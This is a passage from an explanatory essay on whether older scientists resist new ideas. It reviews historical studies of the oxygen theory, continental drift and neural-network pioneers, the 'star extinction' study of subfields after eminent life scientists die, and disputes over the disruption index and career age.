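The adoption of oxygen chemistry followed the same sequence. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. For *Chemistry Transformed* (1978), H. Gilman McCann checked which theory French and British authors used in their papers between 1760 and 1795. Overall, older authors used the oxygen theory less. But the first converts, from 1772 to 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier, and the young took the lead only after 1785, during the decade of mass conversion. In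 1791 Lavoisier wrote that the young chemists were all adopting his theory and that he considered the revolution accomplished.

McCann's early converts might have been persuaded more by friendship than by the security of their posts, and his method counts prolific authors many times. His data also can't independently test Messeri's hypothesis, because Messeri already knew the result and cited it as support before he turned to geology. Chemists also had a simpler reason to wait. Mercier argues that Lavoisier himself had not fully worked out his theory at first, that chemists accepted his solid methods and results from the start, and that they accepted the theory within years once it explained the main phenomena.

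The evidence on Darwin is harder to interpret. If evolution was risky to endorse in 1860 and safe by 1867, Messeri's hypothesis predicts that older scientists led at first and younger ones later. Over the whole decade, these two tendencies could cancel out, producing Hull's finding that age made no difference to how quickly scientists accepted evolution. Analyzing converts before and after about 1864 separately would test this.

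Messeri compared when scientists of different ages accepted the theory, but he did not measure whether endorsing it harmed anyone's career, so the early gap could have other explanations. The older scientists may have been readier to accept moving continents because of what they heard as students, and not because their jobs were safe. Oreskes describes a lively debate about drift in the 1920s and early 1930s, which ended in America after 1933, when the geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis offered another explanation for the matching fossils on different continents. A scientist with a career age of 33 in 1963 had started in 1930, during that debate. One with a career age of 14 had started in 1949, when most American teachers would have treated the question as closed.

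A British sample would help to separate these explanations. Wegener's theory was better received in Europe, so British geologists risked less by supporting drift. If Messeri is right, young geologists should have taken the lead sooner in Britain than in America, or the early gap between age groups should at least have been smaller. The cohort explanation also predicts a smaller gap in Britain, because the debate there never closed so completely. But it further predicts that, among American geologists with equally secure jobs, those who trained before 1933 should have converted earlier than those who trained afterwards.

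### Who entered neural-network research

Neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from data, are a harder case for Messeri's hypothesis. They are the ancestors of the deep-learning systems whose effect on established researchers Bao and colleagues studied. In the 1960s prominent AI researchers declared the approach fundamentally flawed, and by the early 1970s perhaps a few hundred people in the world still worked on it. It became respectable in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade several thousand people worked on it.

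Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, surveyed neural network researchers by post in 1990 and received 720 replies, a response rate of 38 percent. They dated acceptance by the year each person began working on neural networks, and called the earliest quarter *pioneers*. They compared 95 pioneers in universities with 282 academics who had entered later. Nearly 70 percent of the pioneers had started as students, against 54 percent of the later entrants. Among people who had started after finishing their degrees, the pioneers were 34 on average when they began and the later entrants were 37.

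The people who entered this field while it was disreputable were, if anything, younger than those who followed. Rappa and Debackere's argument about risk is also nearly the reverse of Messeri's. They argue that students risk less than professors, because students have no reputation to lose yet and a failed project is a normal part of learning, while tenure cannot protect professors' reputations from their colleagues' scorn.

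Both arguments may be right about different people. Students have little to lose and full professors have secure jobs, so someone with a temporary post and a family to support has the most at stake. Messeri could not have observed this among students, because he sampled scientists who were already publishing relevant research. Entering a field also brings switching costs, which are small for students and seldom arise when a scientist only endorses a theory. Hess could support the theory that continents move with the knowledge he already had, but a professor of symbolic AI who took up neural networks had to learn new mathematics.

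Rappa and Debackere raised a serious objection to their own figures. Pioneers who had started after graduating were about ten years older than those who had started as students, so more of them would have retired by 1990 and received no questionnaire. About 66 of the 95 pioneers who replied had started as students. For the student share to fall to 54 percent, another 27 or so older pioneers would have to be missing, almost as many as the 29 who replied. Retirement alone probably cannot account for that many, since someone who entered at 34 in 1965 would have been only 59 in 1990. But pioneers could also have left the field during the lean years, and those with established careers elsewhere had more to go back to.

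The same problem affects the finding that pioneers were unusually committed. They said they would continue in the field for more than ten years at the current rate of progress, while later entrants said two to five. Pioneers also reported caring more about the intellectual appeal of the subject and less about funding or the opinions of leading researchers, and their answers differed little by whether they had entered as students or as graduates. But all the respondents were recalling decisions from years earlier, and the survey reached only those who had stayed, which probably excluded pioneers who cared about funding because they would have left by 1975.

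A later study, Learning Planet Institute's *Quantifying the rise and fall of research fields* (2022), also describes the pioneers of new fields as young, interdisciplinary and inclined to take risks, though it covers only technical fields. Pioneers of a field are not necessarily the people who invent its central idea. Rappa and Debackere's *Youth and Scientific Innovation* (*Minerva*, 1993) quotes Kuhn's claim that the inventors of a new paradigm are almost always very young or very new to the field. The philosopher Brad Wray, whom Fischer cites, instead put the average age of scientific revolutionaries at 38.

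### The theories that lost

All of these researchers studied theories and fields that succeeded. This matters most if Planck was right, because resistance that completely suppressed a new theory would have left historians nothing to study.

Suppose twenty equally good theories appear, ten in fields where senior scientists refuse to listen and ten in fields where they are willing to. Senior scientists block eight of the ten theories in the first group but let through nine of the ten in the second. A researcher who studies only the eleven successes finds this resistance in just two cases and concludes that senior scientists are mostly reasonable, even though they refused to listen in half the fields.

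The bias affects the evidence on early adopters too. The senior scientists who backed plate tectonics in 1963 look farsighted because the theory was later accepted. Other senior scientists have backed theories that failed, and if they did so just as readily, the risk hypothesis would explain their willingness to speak up but not their judgement. Polywater would make a good test. Chemists around 1970 thought it was a new form of water, but it turned out to be ordinary water with impurities, and Diamond published a paper on it in 1988. To find out whether older scientists are better or worse at recognising a good idea, researchers would need the ages of those who accepted and those who rejected both successful and failed theories.

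Continental drift was a losing theory for decades, so it is a useful check on the generational half of Planck's remark, that the young grow up familiar with the new idea. Drift did not gain ground in America after the deaths of William Bowie (1940), whose gravity work had counted against it, Schuchert (1942) and Willis (1949), because the next generation of geologists had learned the case against drift from its opponents. Most of them changed their minds only when the evidence from the sea floor arrived.

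Scholars still disagree about whether it was reasonable to reject drift. Trefil notes that Wegener's theory contained false claims and lacked a mechanism for moving the continents. Oreskes says the missing mechanism does not explain the rejection, because the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed one, convection in the mantle, and many geologists read and cited his proposal. Both can be right, since Holmes's mechanism was not part of Wegener's theory. But Oreskes's point matters more for judging the opponents, because they kept rejecting drift after a plausible mechanism was available.

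These studies also measure what scientists said or did in their own work, but not their effect on others. A dataset of conversions would count Willis, who was 76 in 1933, as one elderly holdout with the same weight as any other geologist, although the explanation he and Schuchert proposed helped to close the American debate for two decades. Only McCann reported something closer to an effect on others. The average age of French scientists fell in the later eighteenth century while that of British scientists rose, and he argued that Britain's ageing community slowed acceptance of the oxygen theory among British scientists of every age, including the young. But he compared only two countries, one of which was Lavoisier's own, and French chemists had other reasons to favour the theory.

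## What happens to a subfield after its leading scientist dies

An experiment to measure how much leading scientists hold back other researchers would remove the leaders from some fields, leave them in others, and track who entered each field. Deaths come close to such an experiment because the timing of a scientist's death usually has little to do with how the field is doing.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent academic scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. It fell most among those whose independent work was also close to the star's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas as well as a helpful colleague. But the study covered only coauthors, and the people a star might keep out of a field are mostly not coauthors.

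Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, counted all the papers in the subfields of star scientists who had died, separating papers by each star's former coauthors from papers by everyone else.

### How the comparison works

The economists started from a list of 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession. Each had met at least one of eight criteria, such as very high citation counts, membership of the National Academy of Sciences, or heavy funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants, which is all the economists mean by calling the deaths premature. The median age at death was 61, and the oldest scientist was 91. A long illness preceded 229 of the deaths, and 185 were sudden.

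The economists next defined each star's subfields. By custom, the head of a life sciences laboratory is listed last on a paper, so they took every paper from the star's final five years that listed the star last. They then found the papers most similar to each of these, using a tool in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of research. The tool compares the words in titles and abstracts, along with the subject headings that the library's staff assign. Each of the star's papers, together with the papers most similar to it, made up one subfield.

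The study does not use citations to define the subfield. Doing so would exclude newcomers who ignored the star's work, and the study depends on identifying them.

Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist in San Francisco who died of cancer in 2003, was last author on twelve papers in his final five years. One of them, on how yeast forms spores, has 72 neighbours in PubMed. Eight of the 72 have one of his past or present collaborators as an author, and 22 cite his paper. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields, most of them about this small, with an average of 76 papers by the time the star died.

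For each of these affected subfields, the economists looked for comparable ones whose leading scientist had not died. They took papers from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star of about the same age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten such matches, including one on the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The economists gave Perelson's subfield an imaginary death date of 2003, the year Herskowitz died, so that they could compare the two subfields before and after the same year. They dropped about a quarter of the dead stars' papers for lack of a suitable match, and ended up with 31,142 control subfields.

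The study needed controls because subfields grow and shrink even when no leading scientist dies. In the raw counts, publication in both groups peaks about two years before the death, which is imaginary for the controls, and then falls. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose a hundred affected subfields publish 400 papers a year before the deaths and 330 afterwards, while a hundred control subfields go from 400 to 300. The affected subfields have shrunk, but they publish 10 percent more than expected from the controls, so the estimated effect of the deaths is plus 10 percent. Every "rise" in this study means more papers than expected, though often fewer than before the death.

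The full calculation is

ln(expected papers) = subfield + age + year + *β*₁ × after + *β*₂ × after × affected

The first three terms control for subfield size, the subfield's life cycle, and the overall growth of science. *After* is 1 in the years following the death and 0 otherwise, and *affected* is 1 for a subfield that lost its star. *β*₁ measures any change that happens to both groups around that date, and *β*₂ is the effect of the death. For example, an estimate of 0.082 for *β*₂ means a rise of about 8.6 percent.

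The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path if nobody had died. Nobody can observe that directly, but the groups did follow the same path in the years before the deaths, which makes the assumption easier to believe.

### Collaborators published less and everyone else published more

After a star died, papers by the star's former coauthors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the controls, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The total rose by 5.2 percent, but with a margin of error that just includes zero. These figures are consistent because coauthors had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so their decline reduced the subfield's output by about 2 percent, while the increase among everyone else added nearly 8 percent.

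The gain is small in absolute terms. An average subfield receives a little over three papers a year from people who never worked with the star, so an 8.6 percent increase amounts to one extra paper every three or four years. The economists could detect the pattern because they pooled thousands of subfields.

The gap between affected and control subfields widened steadily over the ten years after the death. The 8.6 percent rise in newcomers' papers and the 20 percent fall in former coauthors' papers are average differences from control subfields over the whole period. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) mistakenly reported them as yearly rates. NIH grants followed the same pattern, falling by about 23 percent among former coauthors and rising by about 12 percent among others.

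The extra papers were unusually well cited. The economists ranked each paper against all the papers in PubMed from the same year and estimated the effect separately for each band. The figures below are percentage changes in papers by people who had never worked with the star:

| Citation rank of paper | All deaths | Death after long illness | Sudden death |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All papers** | +9 | +14 | +3 |
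| **Bottom quarter** | −3 | +4 | −10 |
| **25th to 50th percentile** | +1 | +9 | −7 |
| **50th to 75th** | +3 | +10 | −4 |
| **75th to 95th** | +13 | +16 | +9 |
| **95th to 99th** | +26 | +24 | +28 |
| **Top 1 percent** | +38 | +40 | +36 |

Newspapers quoted the top row of the table, but the last column, for sudden deaths, casts doubt on that result. Sudden deaths are the better experiment because a star who expects to die can pick successors and see them established, which the economists call "intellectual estate planning". After sudden deaths, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by only 3 percent, well within the margin of error. But these outsiders published fewer little-cited papers and many more in the top 5 percent by citations, and the increase in top papers was about the same whether the death was sudden or expected.

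The evidence that non-collaborators publish a larger number of highly cited papers after a star dies is stronger than the evidence that they publish more papers overall. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though. For example, a paper that draws on two fields can collect citations from both. The rate of the most cited papers rose the most, but these papers are rare, so more than half of the extra papers fall between the 75th and 95th percentiles.

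Azoulay and colleagues report many checks in an online appendix. When they used one control for each affected subfield instead of about ten, the rise among non-collaborators fell to 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to the smaller sample, which is plausible because the margin of error also grew. When they drew the subfields much more widely, averaging about 900 papers each, the rise was larger, at nearly 13 percent. They also considered whether stress from rivals' challenges might have caused some of the deaths, which would reverse cause and effect. Heart attacks killed 14 percent of the stars, and leaving those stars out made the estimate slightly larger.

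Two features of the method call for caution. First, econometricians have since shown that difference-in-differences can mislead when an effect grows over time and cases treated early serve as the comparison for later ones. The effect here does grow, though the large pool of subfields that never lost a star should limit the error. Second, the economists could identify only authors who were on the faculty of an American medical school or held NIH grants, so a star's coauthor in Tokyo or at a drug company would count as a non-collaborator. If such coauthors published less after the death, the rise among actual non-collaborators was larger than 8.6 percent.

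### Who the newcomers were

After a star's death, the growth in the star's subfields came from outsiders rather than from the rivals who might have been expected to take over. The economists measured what share of each author's earlier papers lay in those subfields. Papers by people with no earlier work there rose by 12 percent, and papers by people with a little (up to about 6 percent of their output) rose by 10 percent. People with a larger share published no more there than before, and those with the largest share may have published less.

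The scientists who entered these subfields after the star's death were not especially young. In a draft of their paper, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) split the papers by whether their authors' average career age was above or below 16 years. Output rose by about the same amount in both groups. First-time authors wrote only about 1 percent of the papers, too few to explain the result. Most of the entrants had already built careers on other topics, whereas Planck expected change to come from the young.

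Most of the entrants were not famous either. The number of papers without a star author rose by 11 percent. The economists found a larger increase, about 23 percent, in papers by people who later joined the National Academies or became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biologists. Papers by people who already belonged to this elite, or never would, rose by less. The opening may have contributed to the future members' success, or they may have been good at spotting openings.

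The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but mostly cited work from outside it. Papers closely resembling the star's own work increased by 12 percent, while those on the edge of the subfield did not increase. Papers citing nothing else from the subfield increased by about 14 percent, while papers citing something from it did not increase. Papers citing recent work increased more than those citing older work. For example, a physicist might take up a question about how yeast forms spores, using a mathematical method from another subject that yeast geneticists have never used.

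This could be the start of a revolution in each subfield, but it usually was not. The *disruption index* scores a paper high when later papers cite it without citing the works it cites:

*d* = (later papers citing it but none of its sources − later papers citing it and at least one of its sources) ÷ all later papers citing it

If ten later papers cite a paper and seven of them also cite its sources, *d* is (3 − 7) ÷ 10 = −0.4. It runs from −1, for a paper that later researchers treat as an extension of earlier work, to 1, for a paper that replaces that work. The average in these subfields was about −0.4. The increase after a star's death came from papers with middling scores. The most disruptive papers, the top 5 percent with *d* above 0.53, did not become more common.

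The index is crude, and a paper can score high simply because it cites few sources. Still, the result fits a subject in which one account seldom disproves another. A cancer biologist told Inside Higher Ed that in his subfield some genes can suppress or promote tumours, depending on the type of cell, so two apparently conflicting findings may both be true.

### What had kept them out

Very few of the stars were in a position to block other people's grants and papers, though that is an obvious explanation to consider. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited a journal. Leaving out these six hardly changes the results. Stars could also have written hostile reviews as ordinary referees, which these records would not show, but the economists looked for other explanations.

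They suggest that outsiders choose not to compete with someone so eminent. In the earlier example, Ruiz needed 7.5 years to break even in a new field yielding 14 units a year. If she expected only 12 units because a star there would reach many of the best results first, she would need 12 years. With 20 years left she would still move, but a colleague with 10 years left would stay away until the star had gone. This could happen even if nobody blocked the colleague and the star had never heard of them.

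If this is right, more people should enter a subfield after the death of a more eminent star, and mostly they did. Papers by non-collaborators rose 13 percent after the deaths of stars with above-median citations and 4 percent after the deaths of the rest. When stars were divided at the median of NIH funding instead, the rises were 18 percent and 1 percent. The rise was also larger where the star had written a larger share of the subfield's papers.

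The result is less clear with a different measure of eminence. The appendix has a separate estimate for the "elite of the elite", the members of the National Academies and the Howard Hughes investigators. This group includes the Nobel prize winners and should have deterred people the most, but the rise after their deaths was only 3 percent, with a margin of error that includes both zero and the overall figure.

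Funding separates the subfields most sharply, so another possible explanation is that the star's death freed money. The 452 stars had each won an average of $16.6 million from the NIH over their careers. If their grants lapsed and the same panels looked for other people to study the same questions, outsiders would have had a reason to enter even if the star had never intimidated anyone. The 2015 draft notes that competition for money probably becomes more open after a heavily funded star dies. Studying stars with many citations but little funding would help to separate the two explanations, but the published comparisons use one measure at a time.

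Some subfields stayed closed after the star's death. The economists looked at the more highly cited half of the stars, where most of the entry took place, and divided their subfields at the median of six characteristics. The table gives the percentage change in papers by non-collaborators:

| Characteristic of the subfield | Where it was weak | Where it was strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Papers resemble one another closely** | +22 | +7 |
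| **Papers cite mostly within the subfield** | +17 | +10 |
| **Authors collaborate in a tight group** | +14 | +7 |
| **Star's coauthors write many editorials** | +16 | +9 |
| **Star's coauthors sit on NIH grant panels** | +14 | −8 |
| **Star's coauthors hold much of the NIH money** | +19 | +9 |

Writing editorials is used as a proxy for being a journal editor because lists of editors going back thirty years were hard to obtain. All six rows show the same pattern, with outsiders entering more readily where the subfield was loosely organised and the star's associates had little influence. This suggests that a star's associates can keep outsiders out of a subfield even after the star dies.

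But these splits are correlations, as Azoulay and colleagues say. Deaths strike subfields more or less at random, but close-knit subfields may differ from others in ways that also affect whether outsiders enter. For example, a subfield may be close-knit because its methods are very hard to learn, which would keep outsiders away however welcoming its members were. The differences between the two columns are not statistically significant in the first three rows, and the evidence is mixed in the last three.

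The results for less highly cited stars weaken the case. In their subfields, most of the differences disappear and two reverse, with entry higher where papers mostly cited one another and also where the star's coauthors sat on grant panels. The deaths of these stars drew few newcomers anyway, so barriers had little entry to prevent, which could explain these results. The evidence probably supports only the conclusion that something about the star or the star's circle discourages entry, and this study is too small to identify what.

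### Whether the stars resisted new ideas

The economists present their work as a test of Planck's principle and conclude that it supports his remark. However, they did not record what the stars thought about any idea, so all of them could have been as open-minded as the invented biologist Keller.

One of their comparisons suggests that many of the stars had kept up with their subfields. For the more highly cited half of the stars, they measured how recent the references and subject headings in each star's last papers were, compared with those of other people in the same subfield. The rise after a star's death was larger where the star had been ahead, whereas one would expect the opposite if stars had been holding out against new ideas. Measured by the age of individual subject headings, the rise was 21 percent where the star led and 7 percent where the star lagged. Two other measures showed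 the same pattern less strongly. A star who is up to date is a more daunting competitor than one who has lost touch, so this fits the deterrence explanation well.

On the other hand, the deaths had more effect in subfields that were losing momentum, meaning those that had published a smaller share of their work in the preceding five years. The economists describe the stars there as presiding over declining empires. Both findings can hold if a star is still producing the most modern work in a subject that others have begun to leave, but such a star does not much resemble Planck's elderly opponents of new ideas.

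The study is also hard to use as evidence about old scientists because its overall result, whatever its cause, comes mostly from the deaths of people in their forties and fifties. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 11 percent when a star died at 60 or younger, but by only 1 percent when a star died at 61 or older, with a margin of error from about −7 to +9 percent. Only about a fifth of the subfields were in the older group, so the study could have missed a moderate effect there.

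Outsiders may enter a subfield before a 70-year-old star dies because they expect the star to retire soon, or older stars may have already handed their subfields over to former students. Or eminent scientists may deter outsiders only while they are expected to compete for many more years. In each case, the scientists who most affect entry are at the height of their careers. Retiring a university's oldest professors to open up a subject would therefore remove the people whose absence seems to affect entry least.

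Testing Planck's claim with these deaths would require reading the stars' late papers to see how they treated the outside work that newcomers later drew on. If the stars attacked that work, or never mentioned it even though it was relevant to their questions, the case for resistance would be stronger. If they cited it with approval, deterrence would be the better explanation.

### What science gained

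The highly cited papers that newcomers add to a subfield after its star dies take the place of other papers they would have written. The economists followed scientists who had published in a star's subfield but never worked with the star, and found that their total output did not change after the death. Since these scientists published more in the star's subfields, they must have published less elsewhere.

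This argument has a gap, because the sample includes only scientists who had published in the subfield before the star died, and the rise came mainly from newcomers who had not. The economists left the newcomers out deliberately, because otherwise the death itself would have determined who was in the sample. Their estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a 10 percent rise or fall in output. In the 2015 draft, they used a different method and reached the opposite conclusion, that non-collaborators slightly increased their total output without doing less work on other subjects. It is still unclear what happened to the subfields that the newcomers left.

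Azoulay and colleagues also changed their advice between versions. In the 2015 draft, they cautiously said that the findings made certain policies more attractive, including a cap on the funding of any one laboratory, bonus points for first-time grant applicants, awards to encourage senior scientists to wind down their laboratories, and peer review that hides authors' names. In a working paper revised in June 2018, they concluded more generally that stars tend to keep their commanding position "a bit too long". They added that stars were very unlikely to be bad for science on balance, since they had earned their position through outstanding work.

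The published 2019 paper omits that moral and the list of policies from its abstract and conclusion, and the economists decline to make concrete recommendations. In the appendix, they still say that stars use their power for longer than "a benevolent social planner might prefer". They had good reason to be careful. A new field may need someone to guard it while people share assumptions and methods long enough to build on one another's results. The prospect of leading a field may also encourage scientists to take the risk of founding one. If Keller had known that rivals would crowd in as soon as her toxins became interesting, she might have chosen a safer subject.

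Neither benefit appears in their data. Every subfield studied already had an eminent scientist working in it, and a study of deaths cannot include fields that were never founded. The study could therefore measure one drawback of having an eminent scientist in a field, the work that outsiders did not do there, but not what the scientist's presence had made possible earlier.

The economists also warn against extending the result beyond the life sciences, where most people work in small groups on narrow subjects. In particle physics, whoever controls the accelerator decides who can work, and they expect insiders to succeed a dead leader. To approximate this situation, they looked at the 10 percent of their subfields that depend on large clinical trials, which also need expensive shared organisation. The rise among non-collaborators there was 9 percent, close to the figure for other subfields,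 but the margin of error was wide. In pure mathematics, where many people work alone, a newcomer needs less from the people already there, so a death may make less difference. Whether a similar effect exists in AI alignment research is a separate question, and a field can open up without anyone leaving it, as machine learning did.

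## How scientists' topics and sources change over a career

Azoulay and colleagues could see who entered a subfield after its star died, but not how the star's own work would have changed in another twenty years. Other researchers study how scientists' work changes over a career by using databases of tens of millions of papers to compare what the same scientist wrote and cited at career ages 5 and 35. They can easily follow topics and sources, but not opinions, because a citation seldom shows whether the citing author agreed with the cited paper.

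The largest such study, *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* in May 2026 and covered 12.5 million scientists who had each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the study found scientists combine previously unconnected ideas more often as their careers go on, but displace older work less often. Their references also grow older. The finding about references is the easiest to check, and the one about displacement is the most disputed.

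### Older references

The average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about a month with each year of their career, which Cui and co-authors call the "nostalgia effect". In an earlier draft, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) followed 1.1 million scientists who had published for at least twenty years and found that the average age of their references rose from eight years to twelve over a forty-year career.

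The average age of scientists' references rises by only a month per year of their careers. If a scientist stopped reading new papers after the doctorate, their references would age by twelve months every year, so most scientists must be keeping up with a good deal of new work. The average age of references also differs more between fields than it changes over a scientist's whole career. In the 2022 draft, mathematicians cited papers that were 12.7 years old on average, while computer scientists cited papers that were 7.1 years old.

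Some of the increase has nothing to do with careers. The sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the average age of references has been rising for a century. Someone who started in 1975 would have cited older papers in 2005 just by following this trend. The 2022 draft still reports an effect of career age after allowing for the average age of references in each field, so the effect is probably real, but it may be smaller than a month a year.

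Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports some evidence that scientists stay attached to the work of their youth, as the word "nostalgia" suggests. The paper a scientist cites most often over a career typically came out two years before the scientist's own first paper. Lingfei Wu, a co-author of the research, studied network theory as a graduate student and now finds himself recommending twenty-year-old papers to his students.

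A scientist's favourite reference would often date from around the start of their career even if they had no attachment to it, because in a thirty-year career they can cite a paper from year 0 for thirty years but a paper from year 20 for only ten. To measure attachment, researchers would need to compare scientists' real favourites with those of simulated scientists who choose among the available papers without attachment to any of them.

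Older researchers also seem to push younger ones to cite older papers. Wu and his colleagues found this effect both within research groups and through peer review. To study peer review, they compared the references in preprints with those in the published versions. Since reviewers are usually anonymous, this comparison is better evidence that references get older during review than that older reviewers are responsible.

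James Evans, another co-author, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". This is close to what Planck said, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on references. For the 2022 draft, Cui, Wu and Evans used software to classify 236 million citations and counted any that contrasted or compared two pieces of work as critical. That definition includes neutral comparisons, such as "unlike Smith, we used mice". The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 percent over a thirty-year career, and scientists aimed this criticism disproportionately at people with shorter careers.

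Cui and colleagues later adopted a stricter definition, under which a critical citation must challenge or question the cited work or express a different view. Trained annotators labelled 20,000 citations by hand, and two senior scientists who checked a random hundred of the labels found that 89 percent were accurate. This figure may be a poor measure of how well the annotators recognised criticism, because if only five citations in a hundred are critical, labelling every citation as non-critical would be 95 percent accurate. Some of the criticism may also have been correct.

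### How the disruption index works

To measure displacement, Cui and colleagues used the disruption index. Their version has one more term than the one Azoulay and colleagues used:

*D* = (*i* − *j*) ÷ (*i* + *j* + *k*)

As before, *i* counts the later papers that cite a paper but none of its sources, and *j* counts those that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources. The extra term, *k*, counts those that cite at least one of the paper's sources but not the paper itself. A large *k* moves the score towards zero, because researchers are still citing the older work directly.

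Suppose Ana publishes a paper with five sources. Six later papers cite hers but none of its sources, two cite hers and at least one of its sources, and twelve cite at least one of its sources but not hers. The paper's score is (6 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.2.

Suppose Ana had written the same paper but added ten background references to the introduction. Two of the six papers that had cited hers alone also cite one of these ten. Now *i* and *j* are both 4, so her score is 0, even though her ideas and readers are the same.

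In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) studied 47 million papers and found that the average disruption score drops steeply as reference lists get longer. It turns negative at about eleven references, reaches its lowest point at around thirty, and then levels off near zero.

Cui and colleagues followed 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years and found that the chance of publishing a paper in the most disruptive tenth fell sharply with career age in every field they examined. Longer reference lists could explain some of this. Lists have grown over the decades, so a scientist who began in 1970 could have scored lower by 2010 without changing how they worked. Ranking papers only against others from the same year would remove that trend, but senior scientists may also write longer lists than juniors do in the same year. Senior scientists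 also have more of their own earlier papers to cite, and readers who follow their work will often cite those papers along with the new one, which raises *j* and lowers the score.

Another possibility is that disruptive people leave science early, an objection the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa raised in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*. This could distort a comparison of all young scientists with all old ones, but it cannot explain the decline among the 64,385 scientists, who all stayed for forty years. The work of those who left might have changed differently with age.

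The finding that older scientists combine ideas in new ways does not use the disruption index, but it may not be independent of the finding on disruption. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that across 41 million papers, those that drew on more unusual combinations of sources tended to be less disruptive. Older scientists who wrote more such papers would therefore be likely to score lower on disruption too. However, Baten (2025) found, across 28 million articles, that teams with a larger share of beginners made more unusual combinations. Baten compared teams while Cui and colleagues compared career stages, so both may be right, but the claim that scientists become more creative in this way as they age needs more evidence.

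### Whether the index measures innovation

Larrègue and Gingras argue that a high disruption score does not show that a paper is a breakthrough. A paper cited only three times, which nobody would call a breakthrough, can score as disruptive. If two of the citing papers cite none of its sources, the third also cites one of its sources, and no other later paper cites any of them, the score is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33, which is higher than Ana's.

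Cui and colleagues had reported that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work than countries with older ones, such as the United States, but their graph labelled only some of the countries. When Larrègue and Gingras labelled the rest, Iraq came first and Nigeria second, with positive disruption scores for 57.5 and 56 percent of their papers. India was 26th, with 34.3 percent, and China 66th, with 26.9 percent. Age cannot explain the gap between Iraq and China, since authors in both countries had an average career age of a little over five years.

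Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may be detecting scientists who replace internationally known references with local ones. Huang and Xie's result suggests that high scores may instead reflect missing data. The country comparison uses OpenAlex, which omits references to works it does not contain. If Nigerian scientists often cite local journals that OpenAlex does not cover, their reference lists will look short and their scores will be high.

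Missing references are also at issue in a dispute over whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. The business school INSEAD reported that critics argued in *Nature* in August 2026 that part of the measured decline came from database entries with no listed references. Park, Leahey and Funk, who had reported the decline, replied that it was still large when they used the critics' data and statistical model.

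A measure can fail across countries and still work for comparing one scientist at two ages, since that comparison avoids many of the differences in what a database covers. The tests against recognised breakthroughs are more damaging. Huang and Xie calculated how often the index ranks a celebrated paper above an ordinary one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. It did so 79 percent of the time for work behind the Turing Award in computer science and 73 percent for Nobel prize papers, but only 40 percent for a list of milestones in physics and 26 percent for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. Their own version, which scores a paper against one source at a time and averages the results, ranked the celebrated paper higher at least 94 percent of the time on all six of their lists. However, they used it to compare large and small teams and did not apply it to career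 age.

Cui and co-authors do not seem to have published a reply to Larrègue and Gingras by December 2026, but two of them had already defended the index. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue that the index measures only whether a paper displaces its own most-cited source, as light bulbs replaced candles. This answers the objection about three citations, because a minor paper can displace another minor paper. But it also makes the finding about age less important, since that finding may mean only that younger scientists' papers more often replace the work they build on, whether or not that work mattered.

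Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, distinguish papers that later authors build on from those they only use. For example, biologists cite the article on the image-analysis program ImageJ because they used the program, and have no reason to cite earlier software or other studies that used ImageJ. About 74 percent of the citations that the disruption index counts as disruptive reflect this kind of use.

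Fang and Evans separated papers that others build on from papers that others only use. Career age had a weak positive association with the first kind and a strong negative one with the second. So the decline that Cui and colleagues found may largely mean that younger scientists write more of the papers that others use as tools. Larrègue and Gingras would probably object to Fang and Evans's measure as well, since it too infers a paper's contribution from its citation pattern. But it identified Nobel prize papers better than the disruption index did.

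### The end of compulsory retirement

In 1994, American universities lost the right to make professors retire at 70. Cui and colleagues compared the average age of references in American and British papers and concluded that the change had caused American scientists to cite older literature. They did not follow individual professors who suddenly expected longer careers, which could have been a good test of whether the time and effort of switching keep older scientists in their fields.

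Larrègue and Gingras point out that the estimated effect is only about 0.3 years and is statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999. Even that looks too large to come only from the papers of the professors who stayed on. If those professors had a career age of 45, the average American author had one of 10, and references get a month older with each year of career, the professors' references would be about 2.9 years older than the average author's. To raise the national average by 0.3 years, they would have to write about a tenth of all American papers, which is hardly possible for people over 70. They would also need to have changed what their younger colleagues cited.

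The timing is also wrong, because in the data that Cui and colleagues used, the gap between the two countries began to open around 1989, five years before the change. Larrègue and Gingras found almost no gap in another database, Web of Science, where the average reference was 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 in British ones from 1995 to 2024. This is the strongest part of their critique because it does not depend on what the disruption index means.

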